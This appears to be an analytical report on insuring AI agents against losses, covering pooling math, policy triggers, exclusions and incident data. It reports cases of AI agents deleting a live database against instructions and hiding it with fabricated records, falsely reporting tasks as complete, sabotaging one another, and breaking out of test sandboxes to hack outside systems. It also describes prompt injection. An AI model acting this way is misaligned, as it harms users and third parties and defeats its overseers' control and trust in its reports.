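# How Insurers Can Estimate and Price the Risks of Misaligned or Misused AI Agents

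## How insurance works and what it would have to cover

Insurance for AI agents covers the losses that these systems cause. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools, for instance by sending email, moving money or changing a database, with little or no human approval of each step. Some losses come from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Others come from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and many come from plain mistakes. Insurers have priced the risk of shipwrecks since the fourteenth century and of computer break-ins for a couple of decades, but they have to price the risk of misaligned or misused agents with almost no record of claims.

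Much of the thinking on how to insure AI agents comes from people who want the market to exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) lays out a plan for that market, from collecting incident data to paying claims. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which underwrites AI risk, meaning that it decides which risks to accept and on what terms. The 36 co-authors include employees of the insurer QBE, the insurance broker Aon, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, though according to a disclaimer, only Trout necessarily endorses every claim. Trout's company gains if readers conclude that AI risk is both serious and insurable, and several of the headline figures are its own estimates, so those figures need checking individually. The paper does acknowledge two limits that a pure sales document would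 leave out: private insurers cannot carry the largest losses, and they will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

### Pooling

A firm that might lose a lot of money, but probably won't, pays an insurer a smaller, certain sum to cover the loss if it happens. The insurer can afford this because it makes the same deal with many firms.

The example insurer is an invented company that covers 1,000 similar software firms, each of which runs one million agent tasks a year. An ordinary insured claim averages $0.8 million, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of $0.8 million. The frequency of claims is hard to estimate, so the example uses a placeholder, a 2% chance that a firm has one claim in a year. Each firm's expected loss is frequency times average severity, which is 0.02 × $0.8 million, or $16,000 a year. But on average a firm has no claims in 49 years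 out of 50 and a single claim, which may be $1 million or more, in the other. The standard deviation of its annual loss is about $159,000, ten times the expected loss.

If the 1,000 firms' losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them expects $16 million of claims a year, with a standard deviation of about $5 million. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of firms, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. Each firm's share is still $16,000 on average, but its standard deviation falls from $159,000 to about $5,000. With 100,000 firms, it would be about $500.

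Everything hangs on the word "independent". Suppose that a single fault hits all 1,000 firms or none of them. The expected loss is still $16 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and around $800 million in the other one, and each new customer makes that bill bigger. Real portfolios lie somewhere in between. If σ is the standard deviation of one firm's annual loss, n the number of firms and ρ the correlation between any two firms' losses, then

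$$\text{spread of each firm's share} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

Even a small correlation can greatly widen the spread. At ρ = 0.01, which most people would struggle to notice in a chart, the example insurer's spread rises from about $5,000 per firm to about $16,700, and adding customers cannot bring it below $15,900.

Pooling also does not correct a wrong estimate, and a larger pool makes the resulting shortfall more certain. If the example insurer assumes a 2% chance of a claim but the true chance is 4%, it collects enough to cover $16 million of claims and pays about $32 million.

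Insurers judge whether a risk is insurable using a standard checklist that Berliner drew up in 1982. Its eight criteria include that losses occur at random, that the largest possible loss is bearable, and that the buyer does not know far more about the risk than the insurer does. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses the eight to six for AI. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applies Berliner's checklist to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It identifies three main weaknesses: the maximum possible loss, the size of the average loss, and the gap between what buyers and insurers know.

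### The working parts of a policy

The premium is the price the policyholder, the firm buying the insurance, pays in advance. The deductible is the part of a loss the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. For example, a firm might pay a $40,000 premium for a year's cover, with a $100,000 deductible and a limit of $1 million above the deductible. If an agent causes a $2 million loss, the firm bears the first $100,000, the insurer pays the next $1 million, and the firm bears the remaining $900,000.

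Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. Another company might agree to pay whatever part of an insurer's claims in a year exceeds $30 million. Insurers rely heavily on reinsurance for young lines of business. For example, they pass about half of all cyber insurance premiums on to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues.

An insurer must have enough capital, the money it holds beyond what it has set aside for expected claims, to pay the losses it does not pass on to others. An insurer that expects $16 million of claims and wants to survive a year with $50 million of claims needs about $34 million more. Regulators typically base the minimum capital on the 1-in-200-year loss, the annual loss that an insurer has a 0.5% chance of exceeding. Investors want a return on this capital, so a risk whose losses arrive rarely and all at once costs more to insure than one with the same expected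 loss spread more evenly over time.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. A firm whose policy covers a deleted database, for example, has less reason to pay an engineer to approve its agent's changes. Adverse selection occurs when riskier firms are more likely to buy insurance. If an insurer charges every firm the same price, firms whose agents can move customers' money will sign up, while those whose agents only draft meeting notes will find the price too high and leave. The insurer's customers are then riskier on average than it assumed when it set the price.

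There is already some sign of adverse selection. In a survey of 600 people who decide on or influence corporate insurance purchases in six countries, Jia and colleagues found the strongest interest in AI cover among firms that use generative AI heavily or have had serious failures with it. They call this a hint, and that caution seems right because heavy users also have more to insure.

### Who would buy it, and for what

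Model providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the general AI models. Other companies, such as Cursor (programming), ElevenLabs (voice) and Harvey (legal work), build agents on those models. A third group of firms uses agents inside their own business. Trout and colleagues give the examples of JP Morgan Chase, the healthcare group Kaiser Permanente and the law firm Orrick. Pooling works for the builders and users because there are thousands of them, but it works badly for the handful of model providers, each of which has enormous potential losses. The example insurer's 1,000 customers are firms that run agents on other companies' models.

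All of these buyers face two kinds of loss. The first is damage to the policyholder itself, called first-party loss. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a company blog post, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant. A financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted entry, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept retrying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Nobody had attacked the agent. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, stresses to insurers whose experience is in cyber cover that an agent can cause a serious loss without a security breach.

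Liability is the other kind, in which the agent harms a customer, a business partner or a stranger, who then sues. Who needs liability cover depends on whom the courts hold responsible, which Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) examine under American law in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*. (Gabriel Weil is also one of Trout's co-authors, so the two works are not fully independent.) When a system fails because it is inadequate or misaligned, they expect liability to fall mostly on its developers and providers. A user may share the liability for unreasonably deploying a system in a role that the user knew or should have known it could not handle. A person who misuses a system is liable, but may have no assets that a court can reach. Victims then have a strong reason to sue the developer, but whether they can win is an open legal question.

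A supplier's failure can also cause a loss. If a model provider's service goes down, a policyholder's business may stop too, and the loss need not involve the policyholder's own agent or a lawsuit. Insurers sell cover for this, called contingent business interruption.

More than 90% of respondents in the Geneva Association survey saw a need for insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, though their answers didn't commit them to buying it. Their ranking of worries is perhaps more useful to an insurer. Cybersecurity came first, then liability to others, then disruption of their firms' own operations.

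### What goes wrong

The best-documented failure, and one of the cheapest, involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled that out. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the refund, but did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian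 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Insurers often cite this case as an example of unreliable output, and it does show a company paying for what its software told a customer. But it is weak evidence about agents, because the chatbot answered questions and took no actions. In Zhu's terms, the chatbot posed information risk, while an agent adds action risk because it can carry out a bad decision itself. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case does not show how often current models make things up.

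In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite explicit instructions to do nothing without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it by hand. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases. Trout and colleagues, who use the episode as their example of misalignment, add that the agent fabricated about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

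Applying that label takes some judgement. Trout and colleagues count any pursuit of an objective that diverges from what the developer or customer intended, even if it results from a misunderstanding. Weil and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a misaligned system is able to do the job but has conflicting goals. If the system isn't able to do the job, they call that a capabilities failure. Replit's agent could fit either category. Its own explanation, which included an admission of "panicking", is generated text and therefore weak evidence of the cause. The distinction might not matter to an insurer when paying the claim, but it should matter when forecasting the next one. Weil and colleagues expect capabilities failures to become rarer and milder as models improve, while harm from misalignment may grow as more capable systems do more damage.

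A security flaw causes a loss only if someone exploits it. Trout and colleagues give the example of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, which has more than 40,000 users. An autonomous agent found a flaw in it and within two hours could read and rewrite its database, including the standing instructions that govern how the AI responds. Code Wall, which published the account, ran the attack as a demonstration, and there was no known loss. Agents also have a weakness that ordinary software lacks. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them.

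Agents can also fail together in ways that none would alone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and free run of their own virtual machines, then had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks and try to break them. Some of the agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information or reported tasks as complete when they were not. One disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret. Trout and colleagues cite a subtler, multi-agent example from this study. Two agents received the same scam message and each correctly classed it as fake, but they treated their agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently.

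Anthropic saw open conflict between agents in its own experiment, which the technology site Machine covered in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). The company gave several agents access to one computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. Within four hours of detecting one another, the agents were sabotaging each other's work and shutting down each other's processes. This experiment and the one by Shapira and colleagues show that a kind of loss is possible, but insurers can't use them to estimate whether it will occur once in a thousand firm-years or once in ten. Anthropic built the conflict into the instructions, and Shapira and colleagues went looking for failures, because one counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability.

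In criminal misuse, the AI system may do exactly what its user wants. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude for espionage against dozens of targets, with the AI carrying out 80–90% of the tactical work without human intervention. The victim of such an attack may not use AI at all, so the number of agent tasks a policyholder runs, though a natural measure of its exposure to accidents, may have little to do with its exposure to attacks. Insurance can also encourage crime. Some scholars find that cover for ransomware, in which criminals lock up a firm's data and demand payment, has made the crime more profitable.

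### What counts as a catastrophe

Insurers and AI policy writers use the word "catastrophe" for very different things. Insurers apply it to losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The all-or-nothing fault described earlier, which costs 1,000 software firms $0.8 million each, would qualify even if it injured no one. People who write about AI policy usually mean far larger harm, such as an engineered pandemic or humans losing control of advanced AI systems.

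Trout and colleagues follow the insurers' usage, in which a catastrophe starts at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, and add a second threshold at about $50 billion. Losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. They call losses above $50 billion societal-scale risk, for which they expect virtually no private cover and look mainly to governments. They place the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update from a security company disabled computers around the world, below this threshold, with US losses of some tens of billions of dollars. The attacks of September 11, 2001 (about $150 billion in 2026 dollars) and the COVID-19 pandemic (about $20 trillion) fall above it. They describe the $50 billion figure as a rule of thumb, and their categories are rather vague for losses between the "low tens of billions" and $50 billion.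 Misalignment can produce losses at either end of the scale, from a deleted database to a loss of control over advanced systems, and most of the insurance plan concerns the lower end.

### Three obstacles to a price

Insurers have little loss history for AI agents. Many lawsuits settle privately or take years to resolve, and a failing agent may keep producing plausible output, so nobody notices a loss to report. But cyber insurers also started with little loss history, and Zhu notes that they relied on scenarios and measures of exposure long before they had many claims to study.

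Fast change is harder to overcome, because it makes the data that insurers do collect out of date. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. A one-year policy would span three doublings, so by renewal agents could be handling tasks eight times as long as when the insurer priced the policy.

Pooling risk works less well when the same cause can lead to losses for many policyholders. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

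## Defining the insured event and measuring exposure

The example insurer assumes a 2% chance that a firm has a claim in a year, but that figure depends on what the policy counts as a claim. Suppose that agents at its 1,000 firms cause 50 losses a year. Of these, 25 are smaller than the deductible and 5 result from acts a manager deliberately ordered, which the policy excludes. The other 20 become claims, which gives the 2%. Now suppose the policy pays only when someone has broken into a computer system, which happened in 5 of those 20 cases. The frequency drops to 0.5% and, if the average claim stays the same, the insurer's expected losses drop from $16 million a year to $4 million, even though the agents behave the same way.

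Most cyber policies are closer to the narrow version. They are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorized access or an attack on a server, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But an agent can do damage with access its owner gave it, as Replit's did when it deleted a customer's database. The same article describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data.

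### Three disclosures in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and searched Hugging Face's live systems for the test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models.

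Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left the connection open. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta announced a similar case a week later and blamed it on a misconfiguration by Irregular.

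Nobody reported significant damage, so these cases have not tested any policy wording. Hugging Face would have the simplest claim. An intruder entered its systems without permission, so an ordinary cyber policy would probably cover the cost of investigating, unless the policy's definition of an attacker excludes software acting without a human's direction.

OpenAI's coverage is less clear. If Hugging Face had sued, OpenAI might have turned to general liability insurance, but that mainly covers injury and property damage. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance (E&O) covers clients' losses from faulty products and services, but OpenAI was running an internal test rather than serving a client. The liability section of a cyber policy seems more likely to cover the claim, though the insurer might object that OpenAI had told the models to attack something. Irregular may have the most conventional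 claim, because E&O is meant to cover mistakes such as setting up a client's test environment wrongly.

### The trigger

The trigger is the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. The table draws on Zhu's comparison of products, with illustrative losses in the last column.

| Type of policy | What must happen | An agent loss it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security, privacy or media event | An agent with valid access deletes a database |
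| Technology E&O | A faulty product or service costs a client money | An agent damages only the policyholder's own business |
| General liability | Bodily injury or property damage | A customer loses money by following bad advice |
| Standalone AI liability | An AI error or underperformance harms someone else | An agent runs up charges for its owner |
| Performance warranty | Measured performance falls below an agreed threshold | An agent with a good average makes one ruinous payment |

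Some newer policies cover several of these gaps at once. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized firms, bases one on an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the term includes an AI tool exceeding its authorized scope, acting without required approval, exposing data, producing inaccurate output or being manipulated by an outsider. The policy can pay for claims by other people and for the buyer's own losses, including money sent to the wrong place and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop.

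With a trigger this broad, the number of AI Incidents at a firm is a poor predictor of how many claims it will make, because AI tools produce inaccurate output every day. The number of claims depends much more on which costs the policy covers and how large the deductible is.

"Authorized scope" also assumes that someone has set the scope. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, which exceeds their authority on almost any reading. But Anthropic's instructions placed no limits on where Claude could look for its target. A lawyer could argue that Claude stayed within its instructions while breaking into three organizations, although the loss might still be covered under the policy's reference to unsafe output.

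An occurrence policy covers events that happen during the policy year, even if the claim arrives later, while a claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the year. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't find them until late July. The two victims it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. When losses are this easy to miss, an insurer selling occurrence cover could wait years to learn whether its loss estimate was right.

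### Attribution

Liability insurance also depends on who caused the loss, which could be an outside attacker, the firm using the agent, the company that built the agent, or the model provider. An insurer that pays a victim can usually try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so who caused the loss still matters after the victim has been paid.

The people involved may describe the same event very differently. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that its model had conducted "an autonomous attack". Irregular said there had been no escape from the test environment and no sophisticated cyber action, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model can attack a company by itself after a human mistake has made the attack possible.

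Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It has an interest in that conclusion, and the evidence it published is mixed. Its newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An insurer would have trouble assigning a loss from those runs to a single cause.

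Zhu recommends that policies require logs, approval records and model version histories, because without them nobody can reconstruct what happened. Insurers can set security conditions in the same way. Zhu also recommends agreeing in advance how to divide a loss with mixed causes. For example, Vanguard AI, a product from the insurer Chaucer and the AI specialist Armilla, sets rules for splitting losses between cyber, technology and AI cover.

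A firm that uses another company's model should not count on the provider to cover its losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise customers some protection against claims such as copyright infringement, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that providers will not accept open-ended liability for everything customers build.

### Exclusions

Until recently, most insurers' policies neither named nor excluded AI losses, an arrangement known as silent coverage. Insurers are now removing some of this coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues.

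These clauses may matter less for agents than their spread suggests, because general liability policies were already unlikely to cover a deleted database or a mistaken payment. Berkley's broader exclusion is more serious because it applies to E&O policies and the policies that protect company directors. The effect of these exclusions also depends heavily on how courts read "arising out of", which could cover any loss in which AI played some part.

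Cyber insurers, by contrast, have more often clarified how existing wording applies to AI than excluded AI, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for example, says its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident if AI led to it. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for failures of a single model that affect many organizations at once. Under that exclusion, customers would bear the losses that insurers find hardest to absorb.

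Almost all insurance excludes harm that the policyholder intended. This rules out cover for a firm that uses its own agent to attack a competitor, but not for a firm whose agent a criminal has manipulated. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when an employee breaks company rules by using an unapproved AI tool.

### One event or many

Deductibles and limits often apply to each event, so the policy must say when several losses count as one event. Suppose an agent makes 40 wrong payments of $50,000 each under the policy described earlier, which has a $100,000 deductible and a $1 million limit above it. The insurer pays $1 million if the losses count as one event, but nothing if they count as 40, because each is smaller than the deductible. For ten wrong payments of $300,000 each, counting them separately instead raises the insurer's payment from $1 million to $2 million, unless the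 policy also caps the total for the year.

Insurers could count Anthropic's incidents as one event by cause (a misunderstanding about internet access), three by organization affected, or six by test run. The same question arises on a larger scale in reinsurance that pays per event, since one faulty model might lead a thousand policyholders to make claims.

The example insurer's policy covers losses that a policyholder's AI agent causes by exceeding its authority or by making a mistake within that authority, including when an outsider has manipulated the agent. The policy pays for the policyholder's own losses and its liability to others. It excludes harm that the policyholder's managers intended and treats all losses at one policyholder from the same fault as one claim.

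### What is on sale

Affirmative coverage, which names AI losses and sets terms for them, is growing from a small base. Cowbell's AI liability policy will be available from January 1, 2027. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it will be sold on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators do not approve the wording and no state guarantee fund pays claims if the insurer fails. Cowbell also offers larger firms a cyber policy with explicit AI cover and limits of up to $10 million. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. It has raised $10 million (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026), less than the example insurer expects to pay in claims in a year.

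*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Alex Leung and four colleagues, is the most detailed map of the market. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs, with AI models helping to find sources. They classed a threat as affirmatively covered if public materials named or clearly described it, as silent if coverage would depend on disputed wording, and as excluded if the wording ruled it out. A fourth code was for products with no public position on the threat.

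About two thirds of the pairs, 969, fell into that last group. Of the other 461, 53% were affirmative, 28% silent and 20% excluded. The researchers worked mostly from marketing material, not signed contracts, and they call their affirmative count an upper bound. More than half of the products they chose were AI policies to begin with, and a start-up's policy counts as much as a standard cyber policy sold by many large insurers. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that insurers cover half of AI risk.

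Eight products affirmatively covered hallucination, in which a model makes things up, but none covered the losses that accumulate across many insurers' customers when one widely used model fails. The researchers regard this accumulation as the only truly new problem for insurability in their study.

A companion study compared the map with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, yet the incident data contained no cases of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Some of this mismatch probably arises because slow declines in accuracy are rarely reported publicly, but the mismatch also suggests that insurers have favoured perils they can define and measure over those that happen most often.

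### Units of exposure

Once the policy defines a loss, the insurer needs a unit of exposure to divide losses by. A good unit rises and falls with expected losses, is easy to check, and is hard to manipulate. No single unit does well on all three.

Revenue is easy to check as a measure of exposure because firms already report it, but two firms with the same revenue may give their agents very different powers. Headcount is a worse measure, because a firm that replaces half its staff with agents would appear to have halved its exposure.

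Although counting agents seems more direct, a firm could go from one agent to hundreds within hours if an agent starts creating others. In one claims scenario that Bacudo describes, an agent that prepares price quotes gets stuck in a loop and repeatedly launches more agents.

The number of tasks reflects actual activity, and an insurer can check it against logs or group the logs into longer episodes of work. The example insurer's 20 claims from a billion tasks a year work out to one claim per 50 million tasks. But a task might be anything from drafting a reply to moving $1 million, and tasks are getting longer, so last year's rate per task may not apply this year.

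Insurers can estimate severity partly from the value of the assets within an agent's reach. An agent that can spend $10,000 from one account can't directly lose $10 million from it. But the value of those assets doesn't limit liability. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An inventory of the assets within the agent's intended reach wouldn't have included any of those systems.

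Zhu argues that insurers should base prices mainly on delegated authority, meaning what an agent may do without asking. The same model may be fairly harmless when it drafts text under supervision and dangerous when it controls payments, so authority affects both the frequency and the severity of losses. Zhu arranges AI systems on a scale with five steps:

1. Assistants that only produce text, code or recommendations.
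2. Copilots that can use software tools but need human approval for important decisions.
3. Autonomous agents that carry out transactions, change files or contact outsiders.
4. Groups of agents that divide up work and coordinate.
5. Agents that control physical equipment, such as vehicles or industrial machinery.

The argument for considering authority is convincing, but the scale is too crude to set a price by itself. Ten agents working together to summarize documents rank higher on it than one agent with access to the company bank account, though the single agent could easily lose more money. Zhu also treats individual permissions, such as the power to make payments or change live systems, as rating variables, but has no claims data to show how much each one adds to expected losses. Permissions also describe only what a firm meant to allow, and agents can go beyond them, as OpenAI's models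 did when they got into Hugging Face without being given access.

Cowbell already rates firms partly on how well they monitor their AI tools, how much authority those tools have and what controls govern them.

The example insurer can use firm-years or tasks interchangeably because its 1,000 customers are similar. Suppose instead that only half of them let agents make payments. Each firm still has a 2% chance of a claim, but claims average $1.5 million at firms that allow payments and $100,000 at the others. Expected annual losses are then $30,000 for each firm that allows payments and $2,000 for each of the others. An insurer that counted only tasks would estimate $16,000 for both.

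## Estimating how often losses occur from incidents and claims

Actuaries, who estimate insurers' future losses, start by dividing claims by exposure. The example insurer's 2% (20 claims from 1,000 firms in a year) has been a placeholder so far. To replace it with an estimate, the insurer needs to count losses and measure exposure for the same firms over the same period. Public sources on AI failures contain many counts but very little data on exposure.

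A count of incidents is hard to interpret on its own. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If the count doubles, any of the three may have changed.

Mengesha and colleagues apply their method to American chatbot users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate per conversation fell by nearly half. Both estimates rest on the same guess at the number of conversations, so the fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's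 own figures on how often its models respond badly, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots.

They could conclude even less about misuse. They left the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks unclassified because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported.

### Incident databases

The three main public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that all three rely on news reports and use different definitions of an incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

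The amount of harm represented by one entry in these databases varies widely. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm case, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described one death each, while the 2025 entries represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a couple of them summarized behaviour across whole platforms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that one product can also generate many entries, so an insurer that treats each as a separate failure will overestimate how much it knows.

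The losses insurers care about most are probably the least likely to appear in incident databases. A firm whose agent has paid the wrong supplier has no reason to tell a journalist. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports on the social network X of AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims, notes that developers inside companies often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality, and that less technical users may not notice anything odd. The databases also don't show what most incidents cost. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator. When a filing did not disclose the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not reported the cost.

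*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) comes closer to what an insurer of agents needs. It contains 487 records, with duplicates merged, from a search of 17 kinds of source, ranging from security advisories to court records. In 336 of these records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved harm to a real person or organization. Replit's deleted database is one of these 81. Nearly all of the other 255 were security flaws that someone reported before they did damage, or researchers' demonstrations.

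The 24% is therefore not a failure rate, and it depends heavily on who publishes reports. When Kumar and colleagues left out the largest source, an independent security research site, the share of records with real harm rose to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it was 40%. They also found too little information on financial losses to analyse, and each record counts once whether it had one victim or thousands. Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a reason to make failures look common, but they warn repeatedly against calculating failure rates from the registry.

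The registry is weak evidence for or against Zhu's proposal to price by delegated authority. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records on simple assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents, but this comparison could easily mislead an insurer because the two sets of records came from different kinds of sources. Reported flaws and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the system, supplied 76 of the 83 records on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for this difference, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents, though some of the groups in that adjustment contain only one or two records.

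### Lawsuits and claims

Lawsuits are closer to insurance claims, since somebody is asking for money. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 978% rise in cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure sounds more alarming than it should, because a cumulative count can't fall and 2021 was before ChatGPT existed. The data also come from Testudo, a company that sells AI liability insurance.

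Counts of lawsuits vary widely with the definition used. Trout and colleagues mention about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025, but when they filtered a George Washington University database for cases involving generative AI or agents, they found 173 over three years. Some of those are copyright disputes about training data, which the example insurer's policy would not cover.

Insurance claims would be the best evidence, but AI liability claims are still sparse, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's trade commentary *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Cyber insurers have many more claims, but their records show payments only for losses that met the terms of the policy, so losses from AI agents that involve no break-in may never enter the data.

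### Incidents per unit of usage

Trout and colleagues wanted a measure for AI like deaths per mile driven, the usual measure of road safety. Nobody has the exposure data to calculate one directly, so they tried to work out whether incidents were growing faster or slower than usage.

Their incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
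- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine content moderation actions, notices received under European law, and reports to an American child-protection centre
- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits filed over generative or frontier AI.

The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to offset the index's tilt towards consumers. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023 where data existed. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77, growing roughly 100% a year, and the usage index had reached 19.26, growing roughly 350% a year. Dividing the incident index by the usage index gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years.

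They then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series in turn and then each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception omitted both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023.

This test shows that no single dataset produces the result, but it can't remove a bias that several datasets share. If AI failures become too routine to make the news, recorded incidents per use will fall even if the systems are no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that such under-reporting is growing. In their one comparison where the incidents and the usage came from the same company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times. Actions and reports per message therefore fell about 12% in a year, whereas the combined ratio fell by more than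 half per year on average. OpenAI may have got better at catching violations, as Trout and colleagues suggest, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 80% figure.

They acknowledge other reasons for caution. Three annual data points can't establish a trend, and the incident index mixes actual harm with harm that a company prevented or a plaintiff alleged. Most of the usage data concern consumers, while companies that run agents tend not to disclose failures. The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses. Usage has probably grown faster than recorded incidents, but that is weak evidence about how often a software firm's agent will cause a claim.

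Even a real fall of 80% in claims per task would not necessarily make a firm cheaper to insure. If each of the example insurer's customers had increased its usage in line with the index, it would run 19 times as many tasks, and its chance of a claim would rise from 2% a year to about 7.5% despite the lower rate per task. A typical firm's usage has probably grown less than that, because much of the growth came from new users. Still, an insurer that charges per firm needs to forecast usage as well as reliability.

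### Credibility weighting

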